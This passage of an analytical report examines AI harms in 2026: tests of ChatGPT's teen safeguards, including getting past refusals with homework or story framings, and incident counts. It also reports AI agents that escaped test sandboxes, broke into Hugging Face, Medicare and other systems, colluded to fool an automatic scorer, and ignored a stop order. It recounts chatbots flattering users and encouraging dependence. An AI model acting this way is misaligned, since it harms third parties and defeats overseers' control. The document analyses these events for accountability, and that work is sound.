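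These figures describe ChatGPT's users but don't measure its effect on them, and many of these people would have been in distress anyway. Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate could also distort the estimates. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15 per cent.

OpenAI published test scores at the same time. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5, so the failure rate fell by about three-fifths. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the lawsuits.

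OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a desired answer, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Even experts find these answers hard to judge, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, independent work also points to improvement. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, concludes that newer chatbots respond significantly better than earlier ones when a simulated young person says outright that they want to die.

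Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts and found that all four still missed "breadcrumbs", its term for hints of a crisis scattered through a conversation. They often explained a physical symptom instead of recognising a psychiatric emergency. A developer that trains a model on explicit statements may improve the model's test score without helping teenagers who only hint at a crisis.

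### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings, rather than a separate model, that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. With these users, ChatGPT is supposed to refuse romantic role-play and avoid suggesting that it has feelings or encouraging emotional dependence. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child seems to be in danger. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025 and extended them to eating disorders with this launch.

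For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, so the testers could not adjust the standard to fit the answers.

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists considered necessary. General assistants missed a quarter in the study by Brewster and colleagues, but these similar figures don't show that performance stayed the same. That study tested ten assistants on a few scenarios, while this one tested only ChatGPT, on a much longer list of conditions.

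Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and its answers were about half as long as before, which makes them easier to read in a crisis. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that its crisis answers were also generally better in substance. But ChatGPT still talked like a friend, and it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to it too much.

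In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. But the tests can't isolate the effect of the teen settings, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. To isolate that effect, testers would have to send the same prompts on the same day to accounts with the settings on and off.

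The settings also do nothing for a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult. Since January 2026 the company has estimated users' ages from signals such as when they are active and what they discuss. None of the accounts that the testers had registered to adults switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute behind the tests is partly funded by the technology industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. The institute also campaigns for stricter protection of children, so it could be biased in either direction. It showed OpenAI a draft and corrected some facts, but gave the company no say over the rating.

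### When parents get an alert

Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account to find out what triggers an alert to parents. Testers played four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. All four wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the launch, two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant subject. The testers concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations, not on how serious a single message is.

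OpenAI replied that a link between two accounts takes about three hours to become active. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said that most of the testing might have finished before then. This is a serious objection to the alert test, because a parent can't receive alerts until the link is active. Siegel answered that testers had linked several accounts for longer and still received no alerts. The objection doesn't affect the missing referrals, since ChatGPT can mention a helpline without a linked account.

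A second test avoided the problem. From 13 to 16 October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate) tested four accounts that gave the user's age as 13, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the researchers linked each account to a parent's account and waited at least a day before testing.

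The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received nothing five days after the test ended. So an alert doesn't require weeks of history, though Common Sense Media had inferred that it does. Waiting for the link to become active doesn't guarantee an alert. With only one account per country, the test can't show whether location made the difference.

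OpenAI has a reason not to alert parents every time its software detects a warning sign. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15 per cent of them, or 150, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those 150 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other teenagers would produce 135 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about seven in eight alerts would be false. According to Brinsa, trained reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent, which should remove many false alarms but can also delay or stop a genuine one.

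An alert can also do harm. One of Common Sense Media's four fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages warned that "my dad" would kill the writer if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting that father might have been the worst possible response, yet sending no alert counts as a failure in the test. A system that could contact a trusted adult other than the father would be safer for such a child.

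### Asking again

The October test also measured how easily ChatGPT's answers changed under pressure. The researchers put the same 30 questions to each of the four accounts, ten each about eating disorders, drugs and alcohol, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 per cent. They then spent up to 20 minutes trying to turn each of the 71 safe answers into a harmful one, often by claiming that the question was for homework or a story. This produced another 49 harmful answers, raising the total to 98 of 120, or 82 per cent.

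The 41 per cent figure is more relevant to a teenager who asks once, and the 82 per cent to someone who keeps trying, as Adam Raine allegedly did. The 82 per cent may be slightly too low, because OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe. But the pause was itself a safeguard that worked, and a companion app without any monitoring would have let the conversation continue.

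The results depend heavily on how the researchers defined "harmful". According to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*, they counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or any other information that could enable the behaviour, or if it presented the behaviour as positive or normal. An answer that tried to dissuade the user and gave a helpline still counted if it also contained such information. This definition is reasonable for a list of drugs that cause vomiting, which ChatGPT produced after a single question. It is less clearly reasonable for a description of common forms of self-harm, which a worried friend might need and a health leaflet might print.

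OpenAI said the method does not reflect typical use and that researchers do not apply it consistently across AI products. Both points are fair. The researchers chose the questions because they were dangerous, so the 41 per cent failure rate doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong in general. A test of ChatGPT alone also can't show whether a companion app would have done better or worse, and the tests of Nomi have the same limitation.

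OpenAI says the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026). If so, the researchers sometimes spent longer on a single question than the average teenager spends on the app in a day. But the average is a poor guide to how much the people most at risk use it. Raine was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by the end.

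The 41 per cent is not directly comparable with the result of the Center's earlier test. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) found 53 per cent of 1,200 answers harmful, but the researchers collected those answers through the interface that OpenAI offers to software developers, not through a teenager's account in the app. The app's own protections may explain much or all of the difference, so the two results are consistent with some improvement but don't show how much there was, if any.

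### How much safer is a general assistant?

General assistants seem safer per question than companion apps when a teenager is in crisis, but the advantage is modest and doesn't extend to every kind of request. In the head-to-head study, general assistants omitted a referral in about 25 per cent of conversations. Companion apps did worse, but even if they had omitted one every time, they would have been at most about four times as likely to do so. For help with violence, general assistants differed so much from one another that the choice of assistant mattered more than the choice between an assistant and a companion app.

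These limits matter for the claim about where harms occur because general assistants have much larger audiences. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, the typical general assistant had about 85 times as many monthly visits as the typical companion app. Even if the companion app were four times as likely to omit a referral in a crisis, it would omit fewer referrals in total unless its visits were more than 21 times as likely to involve a crisis.

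That is possible, since people open a companion app to talk about themselves and often open ChatGPT for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. If 0.15 per cent of an assistant's users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, the companion app's share would have to exceed about 3 per cent, assuming both groups visit equally often. Character.AI assigned risk scores to users it had flagged, so it probably had the data to estimate its own share.

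## Agents from the largest laboratories in 2026

A chatbot can explain how to cancel a forgotten subscription, while an agent can log in to the account and cancel it. Both can run on the same language model. In an agent, the model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next command. This cycle can continue for hours without anyone reading what the model writes.

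An agent's bad command can directly damage a computer or an account, even if the owner has never used AI, whereas a chatbot's bad reply mostly does harm through the person who reads it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most closely watched developers, admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

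OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, in an environment it meant to keep cut off from the internet. The agents escaped this environment, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model it did not intend to release drove most of the activity, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part.

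*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack, mainly to cheat on their test by learning how to fool its automatic scorer. This did not help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

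The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some of the 198 had no solution. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and that earlier training had reinforced this kind of probing.

METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of the review and could remove confidential details. The scope excluded most events before July, a period in which OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May.

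Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The agents also entered a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

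When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. In this case, a restriction on hosted models pushed the victim of an attack to an open-weight one.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500. Nobody can calculate such a rate for most of the chatbot cases. The security firm Irregular had built the tests, and the test instructions told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding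 between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

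The first search missed some runs. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also described the damage by Opus 4.7 more fully, saying the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had treated the real systems as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, it said it had relied too much on that reasoning. In the reruns, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration let the model reach real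 companies, but it does not explain why the model continued the attack.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. That statement was correct this time, so the 30 per cent figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

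### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that was not a hacking exercise, an agent was researching public medicine spending in Australia. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some information, the agent found a way round the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The agent also wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

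Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's delay in reporting the activity angered the government more. The company spotted the activity in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had needed time to check the facts. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

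### Meta, Google and the British tests

Much less is public about Meta. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) links Irregular's mistake to models the firm was testing for Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Centers complains that the firm won't say how bad the problem is.

In October Trajectory Labs, a research company, told AI agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to stop trying. The company said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, the organisation that owns the mathematics test, could not confirm this. On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch then set up a decoy and a line for messages to its staff. In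 three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the line received 487 messages.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by AAP's count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration was not to blame. OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its own at about the same time, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

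### Tests and public products

Publicly available agents also caused trouble. Atherton lists a Meta support bot that reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts, and a trading bot linked to Grok that an X user reportedly induced to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. In another entry, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to stop.

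| Case (2026) | Who was affected | Reported damage | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, holders of four other accounts | Private data and credentials taken | OpenAI models under test |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July and September | At least four organisations, plus owners of systems that ran harmful code | User data copied, records deleted, credentials taken | Claude models under test |
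| Medicare portal, June | Australian government | Non-public files seen, files written to a server | OpenAI agent under test |
| Epoch AI, October | Epoch AI | Repeated attempts to gain access | Agents run by an outside research company |
| Instagram support bot, May | Owners of well-known accounts | Accounts taken over | Public product |
| Grok-linked trading bot, May | Holder of the tokens | $200,000 in tokens transferred | Public product |

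None of these cases involved a reported death or physical injury, so they are far less serious than the suicides that families blame on ChatGPT and Character.AI. The largest reported financial loss came from a public product, although the break-ins during tests received most of the attention.

### Who could have reported them

Chatbot incidents usually become public because a user complains or a relative finds the messages, but most of the people affected by these agents had never used the product, and the developer held the transcripts. Even Hugging Face, which detected the agent intruding on it, could not tell whose it was. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

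The record depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

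The timing of the disclosures is also misleading. Most came between July and September, but the break-ins began in January or earlier, and OpenAI's first announcement prompted the search at Anthropic. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That caution was sensible at the time, but the later cases make a shared problem more likely.

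People can also blame agents for things they didn't do. After disruptions at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the evidence pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

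### A new form of the same harm, or a different problem?

One can see these incidents as a new form of the flagship developers' old failures. In April 2025, OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for winning users' approval, and it flattered them. OpenAI also rewarded its agents for completing tasks, and some of them cheated. In both cases, the model scored well on the developer's measure while failing to do what the developer wanted. Once the products could act, the same kind of mistake could hurt strangers as well as users. On this view, the largest laboratories continued to appear in the incident record, and anyone who looks only at conversations will miss much of the harm they do.

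The opposing view is that these were security failures whose causes have little to do with how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager. Most of the agents had instructions to attack something and ran without the public versions' safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. If so, the break-ins are almost no evidence about ChatGPT's conversations.

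The second view is right about conversations, because none of these cases shows whether ChatGPT or Claude became safer to confide in. The cases also don't support the claim that harms moved, because there is no sign that limits on chatbots led to the break-ins.

But the second view is too reassuring about the products. The findings about ordinary use come from the two companies themselves, and customers can cancel out a hundredfold reduction by running a hundred times as many risky tasks. Better-isolated tests probably would not solve everything either, because the models' behaviour was part of the cause, according to Anthropic's revised account.

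Whether these incidents support the location claim depends on whether one counts by product or by developer. A strict count by product would put the Hugging Face attack outside the flagships, because an unreleased research model isn't a general assistant. That would make the claim look stronger, which would be misleading because the attack came from the company behind the best-known flagship. It is better to count incidents during tests separately, and to count an agent against a flagship once the public can use it there. The Medicare case shows that the two groups can be very similar, because any customer could ask an agent to look up what Australia spends on medicines.

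## What the incident counts show

Several organisations keep public records of AI incidents, and their totals have risen steeply since 2022. A total can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because people report a larger share of incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from epidemiology to separate these causes.

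### Three ways of collecting incidents

The AI Incident Database depends on reports that contributors send in, mostly news articles. Editors check them and combine reports of the same event into one entry. An entry requires only an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, so it doesn't prove the allegation. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

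Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the record depends on what journalists cover and what a fairly small number of people read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. OpenAI's language models then pick out AI incidents, which have caused harm, and AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Nine of the 17 newest entries in the OECD's *AIM* on 3 December 2026 were hazards. One records Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction, and lists death as the type of harm.

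The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. A language model checks whether a later event matches an existing one, but the OECD says late articles are still likely to end up as separate events. A single death can therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the case settles. New Mexico's suit over Grok's sexual images has an entry dated 1 December 2026, eleven months after the surge.

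Duplicates and general articles about chatbot harm can greatly inflate an incident count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, they were left with three individual cases.

The third source, the MIT tracker, uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by risk, cause, harm and severity (MIT, *How is AI harming us?*). It collects no incidents of its own, so if the tracker and the database both show a rise in fraud, that is only one piece of evidence. Booth (2026) noted in January, in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the researchers had not yet fully validated the method. By June they had run a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers, according to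 MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

The tracker's categories can also obscure chatbot cases. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version with 1,498 incidents, of which 42, or 3 per cent, fall under "human-computer interaction". That category includes delusions linked to ChatGPT, but a chatbot that gives instructions for self-harm could just as well be among the 314 incidents under "system failures", so the 42 are probably only some of the chatbot cases.

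### Why a serious case may never be counted

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must go through six steps to become an entry in an incident database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition.

Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose a dramatic case involving ChatGPT has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six steps, and a quiet case on an obscure companion app has a 50 per cent chance. The ChatGPT case then has a 53 per cent chance (0.9^6) of becoming an entry, and the other has a 1.6 per cent chance (0.5^6). If both products had caused the same number of such cases, the database would hold about 34 ChatGPT entries for every entry about the obscure app.

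### Yearly totals

Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told him that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

| Year | Entries | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123 | AI Index, 2024 edition |
| 2023 | 149 | AI Index, 2025 edition |
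| 2024 | 233 | AI Index, 2025 edition |
| 2025 | 346 | Cybernews |

The two figures for 2023 in the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, differ because editors keep adding incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains. According to Atherton, the editors added almost a hundred entries in February and March 2025, including some for older incidents they had missed.

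The 2025 total is out of date. According to the dates in Atherton's roundups, the database added about 74 entries for 2025 between February and July 2026. If Cybernews, a technology news site, counted incidents by the date they happened, the 2025 total would now be about 420. Because entries are added late, the count for the most recent year tends to be lower than it will be a year later.

A full total for 2026 is not yet available. The database added 101 new entries from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. These figures depend on how fast the editors work as well as how many incidents occur.

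The OECD counted 92 reports of incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. But it also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. If both trends cover the same period, AI news must have grown to more than 3.5 times its 2022 volume.

The falling share is weak evidence that AI became safer, because more news about stock prices and product launches also lowers it. The share for a particular kind of harm can mislead in the same way. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and synthetic media, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If reports on one theme rose from 20 of 92 to 40 of 324, their number would double while their share fell from 22 to 12 per cent.

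The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older software with language models, and has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. Its total rose from 14,530 around the middle of 2026 to about 19,565 on 3 December, or very roughly 800 a month. That is more than twice the 2025 rate, but it is unclear from the total alone how much of the increase is new harm, duplicates, warnings or reclassified old events.

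### Deepfakes and unknown developers

Cybernews found that 179 of the 346 entries for 2025, or 52 per cent, involved deepfakes, according to TechRound. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) found a lower share, almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023. It also counted only 190 deepfake incidents in the database's history up to mid-2025. Deepfakes increased in 2025, but such a large gap suggests that the two outlets also defined them differently.

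MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows a similar pattern. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of its reported incidents. An older version of the tracker attributed 57 per cent of incidents in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35 per cent across all years. Much of the growth in the totals therefore comes from people using AI to cheat or humiliate others, rather than from how chatbots treat their users.

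Booth reports that more than a third of the entries since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton explained that when a fake video promotes a scam on Facebook, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool that made the video. The victim usually has no way to find out which tool it was.

Entries with no known developer leave a lot of room for error in any comparison between flagship developers and others. Suppose that 36 of 100 entries have no known developer, 32 involve a flagship developer and 32 involve someone else. The flagship developers' true share could be anything from 32 to 68 per cent. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 50 per cent, but this assumes that they divide between flagship and other developers in the same way as the known cases. That assumption is doubtful because a fraudster who wants to avoid detection may prefer an open-weight model.

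### The entries from May to July 2026

The database's roundups sort new entries by theme, so readers can check which products appear in the cases most similar to the suicides and delusions described earlier.

| New entries | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 109 | 148 |
| Chatbots and harm to individuals | 9 | 11 |
| of which, title names ChatGPT, its model or OpenAI | 5 | 9 |
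| of which, title names a companion app | 0 | 1 |
| of which, other | 4 | 1 |

Of these 20 entries, 14 are about ChatGPT and only one is about a companion app, Character.AI. Taken at face value, these counts are strong evidence against the location claim.

But Atherton's warning that clusters partly reflect what the editors researched applies here too. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people where he had searched for older cases. That is more than the 11 entries about chatbots and harm to individuals worldwide.

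Some of the ChatGPT entries probably also came from someone searching for a particular kind of case. Five entries about ChatGPT and violence, in Florida (two cases), Finland, Israel and Maine, have consecutive numbers even though the incidents were spread between February 2025 and April 2026. An equally determined search for Chai or PolyBuzz might have produced a different table.

Only about 56 of the 148 incidents took place between May and July 2026, and only one of the 11 chatbot entries did. That entry is about the death of a teenager in Texas and involves an allegedly AI-generated video, but its title doesn't mention a chatbot. Of the 14 ChatGPT entries across the two roundups, 11 date from 2025 and three from 2026. This could be because ChatGPT has become safer, or because many cases take a long time to become public.

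Entries also differ in how much they cover. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 has a single entry for the sexualised images that Grok posted in replies on X, which may number in the millions. Another entry covers FoloToy, Miko and Character.AI together. AI-generated videos of Kosovo voters at airports have two entries, one for those supporting a politician and one for those opposing him. Weighting entries by the number of people harmed would reduce this problem, but news reports often don't give that number.

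### Incidents per user

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Over the same two years, entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 149 to 346. Because use grew faster than entries, the number of entries per million weekly users fell by about 71 per cent, from 1.5 to 0.43.

The calculation shows why a denominator matters, but it is a poor measure of ChatGPT's safety because it divides all AI incidents, including robotaxi crashes and deepfake scams, by the number of people who use one chatbot. ChatGPT's growth is at best a proxy for the growth of AI in general.

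By contrast, a narrower count shows little change in cases per user. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found two individual American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and six in 2025. They put ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The midpoint between each year's starting and ending figures grew about 2.6-fold, while cases tripled. With so few cases, one more in 2024 would turn this into a clear fall in the rate, and one fewer into a clear rise.

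Mengesha and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the harm directly. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of the weekly users of all chatbots discuss suicide or self-harm, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot encourages these users or fails to discourage them.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
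| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, harm per conversation fell sharply, but total harm still rose. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers put the probability of this combination at 59 per cent. They gave a 10 per cent chance that harm per conversation had also risen, and a 32 per cent chance that the data supported no classification.

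The yearly totals don't show how sharply the estimated weekly harm fell in late 2025. The estimates assume that chatbots responded badly 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, then 20 per cent, and 8 per cent from October. In January 2024, with 34 million weekly users in the United States, that gives 34 million × 0.0015 × 0.6, or about 31,000 bad conversations a week. In December 2025, with 243 million users, it gives 243 million × 0.0015 × 0.08, or about 29,000. On these assumptions, weekly harm rose to several times its January 2024 level in the summer of 2025, then returned to about that level by the end of the year.

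This is the best evidence in the data that harm can fall even while use grows quickly, but it depends almost entirely on one company's tests. OpenAI's test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the true share of bad responses was probably lower throughout. The estimates also assume that every other chatbot improved at the same time and by the same amount as ChatGPT. Because they treat Character.AI as if it were ChatGPT, they can't show whether companion apps are more dangerous.

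### Lawsuits per user

Families had filed at least four known suits against Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users before it excluded minors. That is 0.2 suits per million users. By mid-2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 cases over ChatGPT, or about 0.02 per million of its 800 million weekly users. Character.AI therefore faced about nine times as many suits per user.

The ratio depends heavily on the number of users. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate of 45 million monthly users for Character.AI in 2025, which would reduce the ratio from nine to four. Comparing Character.AI's monthly users with the other app's weekly users also understates the ratio, since more people use an app in a month than in a week. With only four suits, chance also matters a great deal. If suits arise independently, an app that attracts between one and ten on average could plausibly have had four.

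Dividing the suits by hours of use would nearly remove the gap if ChatGPT's users averaged 15 minutes a day, because Character.AI's users average about two hours, eight times as long. But Character.AI's users spend that long partly because of its design, so an equal rate per hour wouldn't make the two products equally safe for a user.

Lawsuits are an even worse measure of deaths. Some plaintiffs survived, and some deaths have led to more than one suit. Many other deaths never reach a court because relatives can't unlock the phone, don't suspect the chatbot or can't find a lawyer.

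The number of suits is consistent with a very large number of uncounted deaths or with none. At the worldwide suicide rate, roughly 45,000 ChatGPT users would be expected to die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT contributed to one per cent of those deaths, that would be 450 a year, many times the number of suits. If it contributed to none, lawyers could still find 18 families with disturbing chat logs.

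### The three claims and the missing measurements

Support for the location claim depends on which harms it includes. If it covers all generative AI, the large share of deepfakes supports it, although the unknown developers make that support uncertain. If it covers only harm from conversations, the database contradicts it, since ChatGPT appears far more often than all companion apps combined. Differences in attention could explain much of this gap, but defending the claim would require evidence of the missing companion-app cases.

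The incident counts are almost no use for testing whether harms moved to other products, because they rarely show what a person used before. Sources such as chat logs and court filings sometimes mention earlier products, and the database could ask contributors to record them. But those records would still leave out people who switched products and weren't harmed.

The rising totals are some evidence that harm did not fall. This evidence is strongest for fraud and fake images, where complaints to the FBI and the Internet Watch Foundation's reports also show a lot of harm. It is weaker for chatbots and self-harm, because the estimates suggest that although the yearly total rose in 2025, weekly totals were falling by the end of the year.

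The law will fill few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires some developers and users of AI systems to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities don't have to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law would usually cover a companion app with a few million users, even if its personas encouraged suicide.

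The companies could produce the most valuable missing numbers themselves. OpenAI has published the share of ChatGPT's users who show signs of suicidal planning, but as of May 2026 Google had not done so for Gemini. If OpenAI, Google and Character.AI all reported that share by age group, along with hours of use and results from the same independent test, outsiders could compare the products directly.
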